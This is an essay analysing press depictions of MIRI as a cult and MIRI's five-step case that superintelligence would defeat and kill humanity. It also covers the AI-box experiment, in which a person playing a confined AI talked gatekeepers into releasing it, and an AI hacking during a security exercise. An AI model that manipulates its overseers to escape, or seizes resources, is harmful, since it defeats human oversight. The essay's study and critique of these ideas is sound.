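# Press portrayals of MIRI as a doomsday cult, and their effect on its case against superintelligence

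## MIRI, its argument for a halt, and the words "cult" and "millenarian"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms any human, and humanity collectively, at practically every mental task. On 16 September 2025 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis. It became a New York Times best-seller and drew mixed reviews. Some reviewers disputed its reasoning, while others described Yudkowsky and Soares as prophets, their thesis as end-times belief, or their circle as a cult. Whether these descriptions count against the thesis depends on what it claims and what the words mean.

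### From building superintelligence to opposing it

Yudkowsky at first wanted to build the kind of AI he now warns against. In 2000, at about twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. ("Singularity" means the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee.) Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, described this history in a January 2024 strategy update. The institute first aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then studied how to make such an AI friendly and decided that the assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what is now called the alignment problem, which is how to get a very capable AI to steer toward the outcomes its makers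 intend.

From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mainly built communities of people interested in extinction risks and in better reasoning. It also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, which Singularity University acquired in December 2012. The institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. MIRI (2013) announced the new name and explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan."

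MIRI then spent a decade on technical research, first on the mathematical foundations of reasoning agents and, from 2017, on a more engineering-heavy program. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the second effort had "largely failed." A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 because of the public's reaction to ChatGPT and its successors. Bourgon said that politicians and ordinary readers took the idea of extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in TIME, calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI had become less hopeful about a technical solution and slightly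 more hopeful about governments, so it put policy and communication ahead of research. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* the staff called these their "new top priority." Bourgon said such efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, though more likely than anything else.

### The five steps

The book's argument comes down to five steps.

1. Developers grow modern AI by training it, and they can neither read nor set its goals.
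2. Training for competence produces systems that pursue goals, and these will not be the goals the developers intended.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would take the resources that people need to live.
4. People would lose the conflict.
5. Therefore governments must halt development everywhere.

**Step 1.** This step comes from the chapter "Grown, Not Crafted." In *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast modern AI with handcrafted software. A chatbot runs on a neural network, which is made of billions of numbers that an automatic process adjusts little by little until the outputs score well. Nobody chooses the numbers by hand or can look up what a particular one is for.

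A field called interpretability tries to find out what is going on inside AIs. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes one of its successes. A small language model, asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, answered 9.11. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked at which of the model's internal values were most active on the word "bigger" and found some that usually accompany dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Among dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those values, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in an ordinary five-line program. The paper offers a guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. The heads of leading AI companies have also acknowledged how poorly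 the field understands its own systems. This is probably the least controversial of the five steps, at least as far as reading an AI's goals is concerned. How far developers can shape those goals without being able to read them is more open to dispute.

**Step 2.** This step depends heavily on the word "want," which invites the complaint that the argument treats a machine as a person. *Resources for Chapter 3* defines the word by behavior. An AI wants something, in this sense, if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. It need not feel anything. The chess program Stockfish meets the definition within the game, because when an opponent blocks one plan for reaching checkmate, it switches to another.

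MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction that the institute wrote separately from the book, explains more fully why training would produce this driven behavior. Long tasks in a messy world involve repeated obstacles, and a system that gives up at the first one will fail, so training that rewards finished tasks also rewards persistence. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the book's site, describes a computer-security exercise in which an AI behaved this way although its developers had trained it to solve puzzles in general, not to hack.

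MIRI's claim that an AI's goals will be the wrong ones rests largely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food rather than people who care about spreading genes. That taste once led people to good nutrition, and stopped doing so when someone invented junk food. MIRI argues that training likewise checks only how an AI behaves, and many different goals can produce the same good behavior. The differences would show once the AI had options it never had in training, such as a real chance to take control, and nobody can safely test this in advance. MIRI concedes that machine learning is "much less random than natural selection," so the analogy is imperfect, and how imperfect it is is one of the main points in dispute. Someone who thinks training will produce goals close enough to the intended ones for people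 to be safe can reject the argument at this step.

**Step 3** does not require AIs to hate people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." What those ends are does not matter much. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* gives the example of mining. Evolution gave humans no special interest in what lies a hundred meters underground, but they dig giant pits there anyway because metal is useful for so many other things. MIRI adds rivalry as a motive, since people who had built one superintelligence could build a second with different goals.

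A common reply is that a superintelligence would do better to trade with humans, as rich countries gain from trading with poor ones. MIRI answers that people stopped trading with horses once automobiles did the work better, and the horses' survival then depended on human sentiment. Critics could reply that a superintelligence might have a little sentiment toward humans. *Resources for Chapter 5* calls even a small amount of care unlikely, which returns the dispute to step 2.

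**Step 4** is the claim that such a system would win. Someone playing Stockfish can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves, and MIRI applies the same reasoning outside chess. At a minimum, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, or about two hundred years of thought each week. MIRI admits that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time, but it still expects the gap to be decisive, like that between a modern army and one from the eleventh century. The argument deliberately does not specify how the defeat would happen, so it depends on how closely the world resembles a game in which the better player nearly always wins.

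**Step 5** is the halt. *Resources for Chapter 13* calls a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward." The ban has to be global because, if the first four steps hold, it makes no difference which company or country builds superintelligence. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* describes how a ban could be enforced. The most advanced chips depend on a handful of firms, including the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of one essential machine. Training a leading AI takes more than 100,000 such chips, in data centers that draw as much power as a small city and can be spotted by satellite, so inspectors could find and monitor them. Better algorithms are harder to police, so the paper suggests making it illegal to publish certain research or run certain experiments.

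They call all this a first draft and say they are not experts in international law. The site also carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and MIRI's governance team followed it in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be exempt.

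MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. Bourgon wrote that never developing superintelligence would be "an enormous tragedy." Yudkowsky and Soares would like people to make themselves more intelligent first, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to these smarter successors.

The first four steps describe what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, and they contain no date. MIRI writes in *The Problem* that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but this bears on how urgent the halt is, and the first four steps could be right on any timetable. MIRI's confidence is also a separate matter. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction, without aggressive action by governments, at "upward of 90%." A reader who gave each of the first four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming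 the ones before it, would arrive at about 41 percent for all four together. Reaching 90 percent would require an average of more than 97 percent per step. A reader could therefore think MIRI badly overconfident and still arrive at a risk that most people would find intolerable.

### The people around the argument

Press coverage often mentions two overlapping movements. The rationalist community grew around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well and around LessWrong, the online forum he founded, and many of its members live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Bourgon names it as an example of what MIRI was trying to establish between 2006 and 2012. Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and it funds much of the work on AI risk. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page,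 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless complain on the book's site that philanthropists who funded them spent far more on helping to create AI labs such as OpenAI.

### "Millenarian" and "cult"

"Millenarian" comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Historians and scholars of religion use it much more widely, for any movement, religious or secular, that expects an imminent upheaval to end the present world and, in most versions, replace it with a perfected one. They compare cases against lists of typical features. Scholars use the word to classify a belief without judging whether it is true, but in a newspaper it usually suggests that the believers are deluded.

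"Cult" has moved further from its original meaning. The Latin *cultus* meant worship, and a historian can still write about the cult of a saint without insulting anyone. Some sociologists have used the word for small groups with novel beliefs. In ordinary use, a cult is a closed group under a dominating leader that harms or controls its members. Scholars of religion mostly avoid the word in that sense and prefer "new religious movement," because calling a group a cult judges it before anyone has examined it. One can at least check whether a group fits the ordinary meaning by finding out whether its members are free to leave and to contradict the leader. But knowing how a group's members treat each other would not reveal what goals a neural network ends up with.

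The cult label is much older than the book. In the late 2000s, bloggers hostile to futurist movements mocked the people around the Singularity Institute as a "robot cult", and in 2007 Yudkowsky wrote about how easily any cause can turn into a cult. Chatbots like today's did not exist then, so the label cannot have begun as a response to step 1 in the form it takes in the book.

Criticism of the messenger concerns who makes a claim, why, or in what company. An invented example is "Yudkowsky has been surrounded by admirers since his twenties, and nobody near him dares to tell him he is wrong." If that is true, a reader has some reason to trust Yudkowsky's judgment less, but all five steps still need an answer. Criticism of the argument disputes one of the five steps or the link between them. An invented example is "Training an AI to be helpful leaves it with goals close enough to helpfulness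 that people would be safe." If that is true, step 2 is wrong no matter who believes it. Accepting the first four steps but objecting that no government could enforce a halt is also criticism of the argument. So are the questions that a Lawfare review says the book leaves open, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

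## Religious language in the 2025 reviews and profiles

Most of the religious framing of MIRI in 2025 came in single words. Journalists wrote "prophet," "preacher," "bible" and "apocalypse," usually without claiming that Yudkowsky and Soares had founded a religion. Such a word may be only ornament, in which case an editor could replace "prophet of doom" with "famous pessimist" without changing any reader's opinion. It may also be a cue that invites readers to distrust a speaker before they have heard his claims. Or it may be a premise, when a writer argues that a claim is false, or not worth examining, because it is religious in character. Others can answer a premise because it is part of a stated argument, which a cue does not provide.

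The same religious word can be decorative in one article and a cue to the reader in another, depending on where it appears and what the writer puts next to it.

### Preachers and prophets

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, profiled Yudkowsky in the New York Times on 12 September 2025, four days before the book came out. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (Currier, 2025), a blog post named after the article, preserves its headline and first lines. Roose begins with their first meeting, when Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. In the third paragraph, he calls Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher" before he mentions the book, which cues readers to see the book in that light.

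DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, an Indian newspaper's edited reprint of the profile, has two more religious references. It says that Yudkowsky's beard used to be of "rabbinical length," and it calls Rationalism a movement, or "a religion, depending on whom you ask." The beard is a decorative detail about a man who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. The remark about Rationalism is less innocent. Readers may well remember it, but they cannot weigh it, because Roose does not say whom he asked or why they call Rationalism a religion.

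Roose then spends much of the profile undoing this first impression. He reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI," and that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first major investor. His objections to Yudkowsky's case are ordinary ones that don't depend on the preacher comparison. He asks whether progress in interpretability might give people better control of AI, which bears on step 1. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether recent physics had changed anyone's mind about rocks falling off cliffs, which expresses confidence more than it answers the question. Roose also sees essentially no chance of the treaty that step 5 demands, and he puts his own probability of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. He ends by suggesting the authors may deserve credit "for putting their cards on the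 table." In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a supporter's round-up of responses to the book, Zvi judged the profile "fair, mostly accurate and in good faith."

The word "prophet" appeared in the Times headline on Roose's profile of Yudkowsky, but not in the text that DT Next printed. Editors, not reporters, usually write newspaper headlines. DT Next replaced the headline with a pun on "doomsday," and the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted Roose's opening with a graphic of the earth on fire. Lawfare later reported that the Times had "named him 'AI's prophet of doom,'" as if the phrase were the newspaper's own judgment.

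The phrase "prophet of doom" has lost most of its religious meaning. English speakers apply it to gloomy economists without implying that they speak for God. The Spectator seems to have used it in this secular sense when it called Yudkowsky "the leading prophet of AI doom." The description follows an account of a 2002 experiment in which a person played a confined AI over a chat program and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. At least two gatekeepers gave in. The writer then connects the experiment with manipulation by present-day chatbots, so "prophet" is unlikely to be meant to discredit the warning. Michigan Public (2025) carried a similar NPR report. Its web address contains "apocalypse is nigh," but the report opens with a neutral question about what happens when people make an AI smarter than themselves.

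Other outlets used different religious terms. The New Statesman (2025) used "guru" in its headline, and Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, used chapter headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles." The conclusion Duncan draws from the community's history is about whether the public should trust its alumni.

### A bible and a Scientology manual

Steven Levy, a longtime technology journalist, opened his September 2025 article in Wired by calling the book a "doom bible" and its authors "extinction prophets." Readers therefore meet this religious imagery before any of the book's reasoning. Yet Levy ends by admitting that the authors may be right. He could not easily have ended there if he had used the religious words as premises to show that their case was a mere creed. The words set a mocking tone that his conclusion does not support.

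Stephen Marche, a Canadian novelist and essayist, reviewed the book alongside two other books in the New York Times on 27 August 2025, about three weeks before its publication. He criticized the writing, saying the book "reads like a Scientology manual," with "weird, unhelpful parables" and extra notes that readers reach through QR codes. Simanaitis (2025), in *A.I. Primers*, quotes these lines at length.

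Scientology is the religion that the science fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard founded in the 1950s, and former members have accused it of exploiting and controlling its followers. Marche's literal comparison concerns digressions and layout, and a book can be tiresome to read and still be right. He could have named any badly organized manual, but by choosing Scientology's he also evoked secrecy, high fees and members who find it hard to leave, without having to argue for any of it. The QR codes are an odd basis for the comparison because they lead to a free website where the authors answer objections, while Scientology reserves its advanced teachings for members who have paid to reach them.

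Simanaitis, who blogs about cars and technology, shows how such a line can affect a reader. After quoting it, he wrote that he loved Marche's way with words and would "pass on this particular primer." He is only one reader, and Marche's next sentence may have put him off just as much. It likens the experience to being locked in a room with annoying students on mushrooms. Still, nothing he quotes from the review describes any of the five steps.

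Marche also passed on a substantive criticism from critics of AI "doomerism," who he wrote say that it fails to define words such as "intelligence," "superintelligence" and "will," grows vague at key moments, and so belongs with science fiction. That would be a serious fault in the book, since step 2 depends on a clear sense in which a machine can want something. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, answered that the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20, as Zvi records. Marche attributed the charge to other people, who were criticizing a mind-set and not this particular book, but most readers will assume that it applies to the book because he repeated it in a review.

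The Scientology line became blunter as others repeated it. Book Marks' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page of review excerpts, puts it first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims made for AI, wrote that the physicist Max Tegmark had called the book "the most important book of the decade" and that the New York Times had "likened it to Scientology." He thought the truth was somewhere in between. Marche had compared the book's prose to that of a manual, but Marcus described the newspaper as comparing the book to a religion, and he used that comparison as one end of a scale on which people are supposed to place their own opinion.

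Another review on the Book Marks page is at least as hostile, but the lines quoted from it contain no religious words. That reviewer says the authors rely on "flat assertions and shaky analogies." They could respond with evidence, or by defending the analogy between training and evolution. It is much less clear how they could respond to "Scientology manual," apart from promising to write more plainly.

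### Chatbot users as worshipers

Grace Byron's review in the Washington Post also begins with religion. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* reprints a long excerpt, and Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) identifies Byron as its author. She writes that the world of AI often looks from the outside "like an arcane religion," with its own priests and worshipers. Her devotees are people who follow the dictates of their AI companions or profess love to them, sometimes with tragic results, rather than Yudkowsky's readers. Byron then says that the problem could get much worse if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. At this point in the review, she is using religious language to criticize what AI already does to people, not to criticize Yudkowsky and Soares.

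Byron writes that Yudkowsky and Soares "don't entirely disavow the quasi-mystical dimensions" of the community that Yudkowsky built online. Her example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes everyone who failed to help bring it about, including the dead. She grants that the book mostly leaves such ideas out. But her readers learn about the basilisk, which plays no part in any of the five steps, before they learn why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a disaster. This is a stronger cue than her opening because it ties the strangeness to particular people.

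Byron does describe some of the argument, including that developers grow AI instead of crafting it (step 1) and that an AI might have other uses for the atoms in human bodies (step 3). She objects that the arguments are belabored, that there are too many fables, and that the authors lose the thread "amid all the apocalyptic pomp." She also faults them for ignoring job loss, economic decline, environmental damage and racism, but she presents these as further reasons to oppose AI development. They would broaden the case against AI without contradicting any of the five steps.

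### Religion as a reason for disbelief

Roose, Levy and Byron never treat the religious tone of people who fear superintelligence as evidence that it would be harmless. Marche comes closer to doing so when he remarks that the robot overlords, "feared and promised", are still just around the corner, as they were last year and the year before.

An essay published by the US-based Social Science Research Council makes the resemblance to religion more central. It describes the superintelligence that "AI doomers" fear as "a quasi-magical entity." Under the heading "Apocalyptic Tendencies," it turns to a Wikipedia list of predicted dates for the end of the world, which has more than 200 entries, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. This invites the argument that the warning about AI is probably wrong, because it is the same kind of prediction as the many earlier ones, which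 were all wrong.

Nobody disputes that doomsday predictions have a long record of failure. The dispute is over whether the warning about AI is the same kind of prediction, and a critic who uses the word "quasi-magical" assumes that it is. Yudkowsky and Soares base their expectation on how companies train software. Their reasons may be bad, perhaps as bad as a calculation from the Book of Daniel, but a critic would have to examine the five steps of their argument to find out.

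Kelsey Piper opens her review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by admitting that reviewers are always tempted to use a book to reflect on its author and the cultural moment. She refuses to do so. When a book says that everyone will die if tech companies succeed in their plans, she writes, "the only question that matters" is whether that is correct. Yudkowsky reacted similarly when Roose wanted to profile him. He resisted at first, on the grounds that rational people should care about ideas and not personalities, but later agreed, partly in the hope that the publicity would win people over.

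### What the authors did to invite it

Much of the doomsday tone in the coverage comes from the book's own title. It is a conditional sentence, but the words people remember are "everyone dies." A fuller statement of the thesis, quoted by Roose, is limited to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques," a restriction that the cover leaves out. The authors mean the title seriously. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* accurately told readers that it is neither hyperbole nor metaphor, and Zvi's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions an advertising campaign with the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating." Zvi thinks the book is excellent but would like to add the word "probably" to its title.

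The odds also invite religious comparisons. Yudkowsky told Roose that the chance of everybody dying was 99.5 percent, and Zvi's first round-up puts the authors' estimate of humanity's chance of survival at roughly 0.5 to 2 percent. Such precise figures suggest a measurement, but nobody has made one. Yudkowsky seems uneasy about them too. He complained to Roose that people used to trade predicted dates for superintelligence like astrological signs, that they now do the same with probabilities of everybody dying, and that they should stop making up these numbers. The complaint is reasonable, but awkward because he had given Roose such a number himself.

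The political commentator Matthew Yglesias recommended the book, though he doubts that superintelligence is imminent and does not believe that the chance of surviving it would be zero. He endorses what he calls the conditional claim, that releasing a true superintelligence at the present level of understanding would be profoundly dangerous.

Yudkowsky's most sermon-like writing about AI is probably a post of 1 April 2022, in which he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity." He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard," and Lawfare quotes him as calling survival "unattainable." Roose describes the new strategy as helping people accept their fate, which resembles a chaplain's work, and adds that some readers took the post for an April Fools' joke. The post was less resigned than that description suggests, because Yudkowsky measured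 dignity by how much people improved humanity's odds of survival, however poor those odds were, and so also told readers to keep working. But somebody who knows only the title could easily take it for a call to prepare for the end. Roose writes that by 2025 friends found Yudkowsky less inclined to give up.

Yudkowsky had begun to think about how he looked to outsiders. For the book tour, he trimmed his beard and replaced a golden top hat with a newsboy cap, "a result of observer feedback," as he told Roose. He also withdrew an erotic fantasy novel from Amazon on a fan's advice.

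The book kept its parables, and one opens every chapter. Byron lists alien birds debating the right number of stones in a nest, Aztec warriors who have never heard of guns, and chess-playing professors. The parables teach particular steps of the argument. The birds illustrate how arbitrary one species' values can look to another (step 2), and the Aztecs show how people can lose to a weapon they could not have imagined (step 4). But readers know the form best from the Gospels and children's books, and neither association helps a technical warning. John Pressman, a critic who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, objected that a real and urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time." Pressman agrees with most of the book's individual statements but thinks the alignment problem is much easier than its authors do. Unlike his objection to the parables, that disagreement bears on whether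 they are right.

Sympathetic readers also objected to the style. In Transformer's *Book Review*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim says that the book should be a wake-up call but regrets that it is "such a chore to read." He compares Yudkowsky, whose warnings about powerful AI enticed people as well as alarming them, to a figure from Greek tragedy. The comparison is as literary as "prophet," but it at least tells the reader something about how the AI industry began.

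Some defenders say Yudkowsky writes this way because readers have long misunderstood him, deliberately or not, and made him explain things that might have seemed obvious. David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, likes the style and wished critics would spend less time on it and more on the book's thesis. He also admitted the book had taken him half a week to get through.

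## When facts about a speaker bear on what is said

Words like "prophet" and "guru" describe people, while the five steps of MIRI's argument are about machines and governments. The words may still be relevant. Courts let lawyers ask whether a witness has lied before, because jurors did not see the crime and have to decide whom to believe. Most readers of the book are in a similar position, since they cannot easily check claims about neural networks themselves. It is hard to work out how much a fact about a speaker should change readers' views, and when it should not change them at all.

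### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is the inference that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives smoking as an example. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to find that it causes cancer. The tobacco industry was quick to bring up this history when Western countries later considered bans, though smoking damages the lungs regardless of who discovered the harm.

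People can also wrongly count a belief's origin in its favor. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* treats the dream as evidence neither for nor against the ring, because chemists had to test the idea anyway.

Sometimes, though, nobody can run the test, a case Yudkowsky discusses in his essay *The Genetic Fallacy*. People who cannot evaluate a chess position trust the move a chess computer recommends because they know how the program searches for moves. The origin of the advice is the best evidence they have, but it would stop mattering if they could work through the position themselves.

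Yudkowsky once worked to build superintelligence and now opposes building it. A reader might take this change as a sign of honesty or of instability, but researchers do not need to know about it to find out whether they can read a network's goals.

### Attacks on the person

Logicians call an attack on a speaker an *ad hominem* argument, and they distinguish several kinds. The abusive kind is an allegation of a fault of character or intellect ("he is arrogant"). Others are allegations of bias, from a motive such as money or dogma, and of inconsistency between the speaker's conduct and his words. Many textbooks use the label "circumstantial" for bias, but Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who spent much of his career on these arguments, used it for inconsistency. In *Ad Hominem Arguments*, Walton also lists "poisoning the well," which means discrediting people before they have had a chance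 to speak. A review that calls an author a doomsday preacher before describing his book comes close to that.

Textbooks traditionally treat all of these as fallacies, but Walton did not. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), he sets out the abusive kind as a premise, that someone has a bad character, and a conclusion, that others should not accept the person's argument. To test such an argument, he asks whether there is good evidence for the accusation, whether character is relevant in this sort of discussion, and whether the critic wants the claim rejected even if other evidence supports it or only wants the speaker to be given less weight.

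Most cases depend on the last of these. In one of Walton's examples, a parent tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." It would be a fallacy for the child to conclude that the argument is worthless, since the parent could show a pair of diseased lungs as evidence. But the child can fairly doubt that the parent is sincere, and the parent can answer that doubt by explaining that nicotine is addictive, which is one more reason not to start.

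A critic could make the same kind of point about MIRI. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find an investor, which is odd for someone who thinks such companies will get everyone killed. It is reasonable to ask why he did it. He might answer that he misjudged the founders or has since changed his mind, and his answer would help a reader decide how far to trust his judgment.

The philosopher David Hitchcock goes further than Walton in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. He says a fallacy must be a common mistake in reasoning that often deceives people. When he looked at real personal attacks, he found hardly anybody reasoning from "she is a bad person" to "her claim is false." In 2006, for instance, the actress Brigitte Bardot campaigned against the Canadian seal hunt, and an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper listing her convictions for inciting hatred. Hitchcock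 considers the letter relevant. The press had reported only an appeal from Bardot, with no arguments, and had done so because she was famous, so her standing was a proper target.

Another of Hitchcock's examples is a slide from a Canadian climate scientist's public talk, which said that people with much to lose back almost all criticisms of climate predictions. Hitchcock asked the scientist by e-mail whether he meant it as a warning to examine such criticisms carefully, and he replied that this was exactly the point. The logician John Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, similarly sees no logical mistake in doubting an arguer's good faith, provided the doubt is provisional.

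Hitchcock is probably right about what careful critics mean, but their audiences can take away something different. The blogger Simanaitis decided to skip the book after reading the Scientology line. He never got to the five steps, so no one had to persuade him that they were false.

The Bardot case also only partly applies to MIRI, because Yudkowsky and Soares offer a book full of arguments and a website with more. The part of their message most like Bardot's appeal is the 99.5 percent chance of death that Yudkowsky gave Roose. Nobody can derive that figure from the five steps. Anyone who accepts it is relying on Yudkowsky's judgment, so it is fair to question his judgment when assessing that figure.

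### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, thought that personal explanations were crowding out argument altogether. In an essay of the 1940s he called this habit Bulverism, after an invented character named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realized that he never needed to refute anyone again, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and go straight to explaining how they had become so silly.

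He contrasted it with checking a bank balance. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the figures, because studying the man's psychology won't show whether they are right. His wishes become relevant only after the checker finds a mistake, when they may help explain how he came to make it.

Lewis also noticed that either side of a dispute can explain away the other's view by its motives. A critic can say that people at MIRI fear superintelligence because they need a cause, and MIRI can reply that the critic dismisses the danger because he owns technology shares. Both could be right about each other and still not know whether the machines are dangerous. Lewis was defending Christianity against people who explained it away, and his point also helps MIRI against critics who explain it away as a religion.

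In *Bulverism*, Yudkowsky adopted the idea as a rule for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Contributors had to show why a belief was wrong, or link to a page that did, before discussing what goes wrong in the minds of people who hold it.

The rule is good for writers but less helpful to readers. Anyone with patience can do the sum in Lewis's example, but few people can do the equivalent for step 2, so the rest have to give some weight to what other people tell them.

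### What a witness adds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate that weight. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a 10 percent chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. When a witness asserts the claim, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × (chance of the witness saying it if it is true ÷ chance of the witness saying it if it is false)

Suppose a witness would give a certain warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. The warning is then four times as likely if the danger is real. If the odds of danger were 1 to 9 before the warning, a probability of 10 percent, they are 4 to 9 after it, a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31 percent.

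Suppose a critic shows that this witness would give the warning 80 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real, perhaps because he enjoys giving warnings. The ratio becomes 1, and the probability returns to 10 percent, where it stood before anybody spoke. The critic has removed a reason to believe in the danger but hasn't given a reason to think things are safe. This can still feel like a refutation to a reader who had believed the witness, because the probability has dropped so far.

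The warning would lower the probability below 10 percent only if it were more likely when the danger is not real than when it is. If it were half as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds would fall to 1 to 18, or about 5 percent. Some people's statements do count as evidence against what they say. A con man, for example, may praise only worthless shares. But a person who predicts disaster whatever happens is equally likely to give the warning in either case, so it leaves the probability at 10 percent.

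Losing a witness also leaves independent evidence intact. Suppose the reader also knows of an experiment, unconnected to the witness, whose result was three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The experiment and the credible witness together give odds of 12 to 9, or 57 percent. Without the witness, the odds are 3 to 9, or 25 percent, still well above the initial 10 percent.

Yudkowsky made a related point in his December 2007 essay "Argument Screens Off Authority." He imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. At first, a listener should believe the geologist far more readily. But if both then present full technical cases, with references, and the cases are equally good, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears. His reputation mattered only as a sign that he probably had good reasons, and now the listener can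 see the reasons.

Yudkowsky compared this to a slippery sidewalk. If a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and usually wets the sidewalk, then learning that it is night tells a person something about whether the sidewalk is slippery. Once the person knows that the sprinkler is on, the hour adds nothing. In symbols,

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

If this equation held exactly for the book, a reader could ignore both what journalists have written about Yudkowsky's character and his admirers' praise of his intelligence. He conceded that it never holds exactly. It requires a listener who understands the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises." A real expert is also more likely to know of contrary evidence, and may judge a step in the argument by intuitions that took thirty years to form.

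### Readers who cannot check

Those exceptions apply to most of the people who will ever hear of MIRI. One chapter of a Reuters Institute (2026) paper on journalism and expertise is titled "You're gonna have to trust somebody," which is plainly true for lay readers of a book about machine learning.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts make against each other, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials and reputation among people able to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. The last four are facts about people, and the first partly is too, because a novice who cannot tell whether a rebuttal is correct can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves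 some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of superior knowledge, but warns that a quick, smooth manner is poor evidence, since debaters can practice it.

He calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot find out whether it is true. Some esoteric statements are full of technical terms, but others are easy to understand, and Step 2 consists mostly of the second kind. Anybody can follow the comparison between training an AI and the evolution of a taste for sugar, but very few people can tell whether training resembles evolution in the way that matters. The book's parables may make this worse by leading readers to feel they have checked a claim when they have only understood it.

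Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best resource, because statements that only experts can assess today may become easy to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anybody there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If MIRI's central prediction is true, nobody will be alive afterwards to count it in MIRI's track record, so readers can only go by its smaller predictions.

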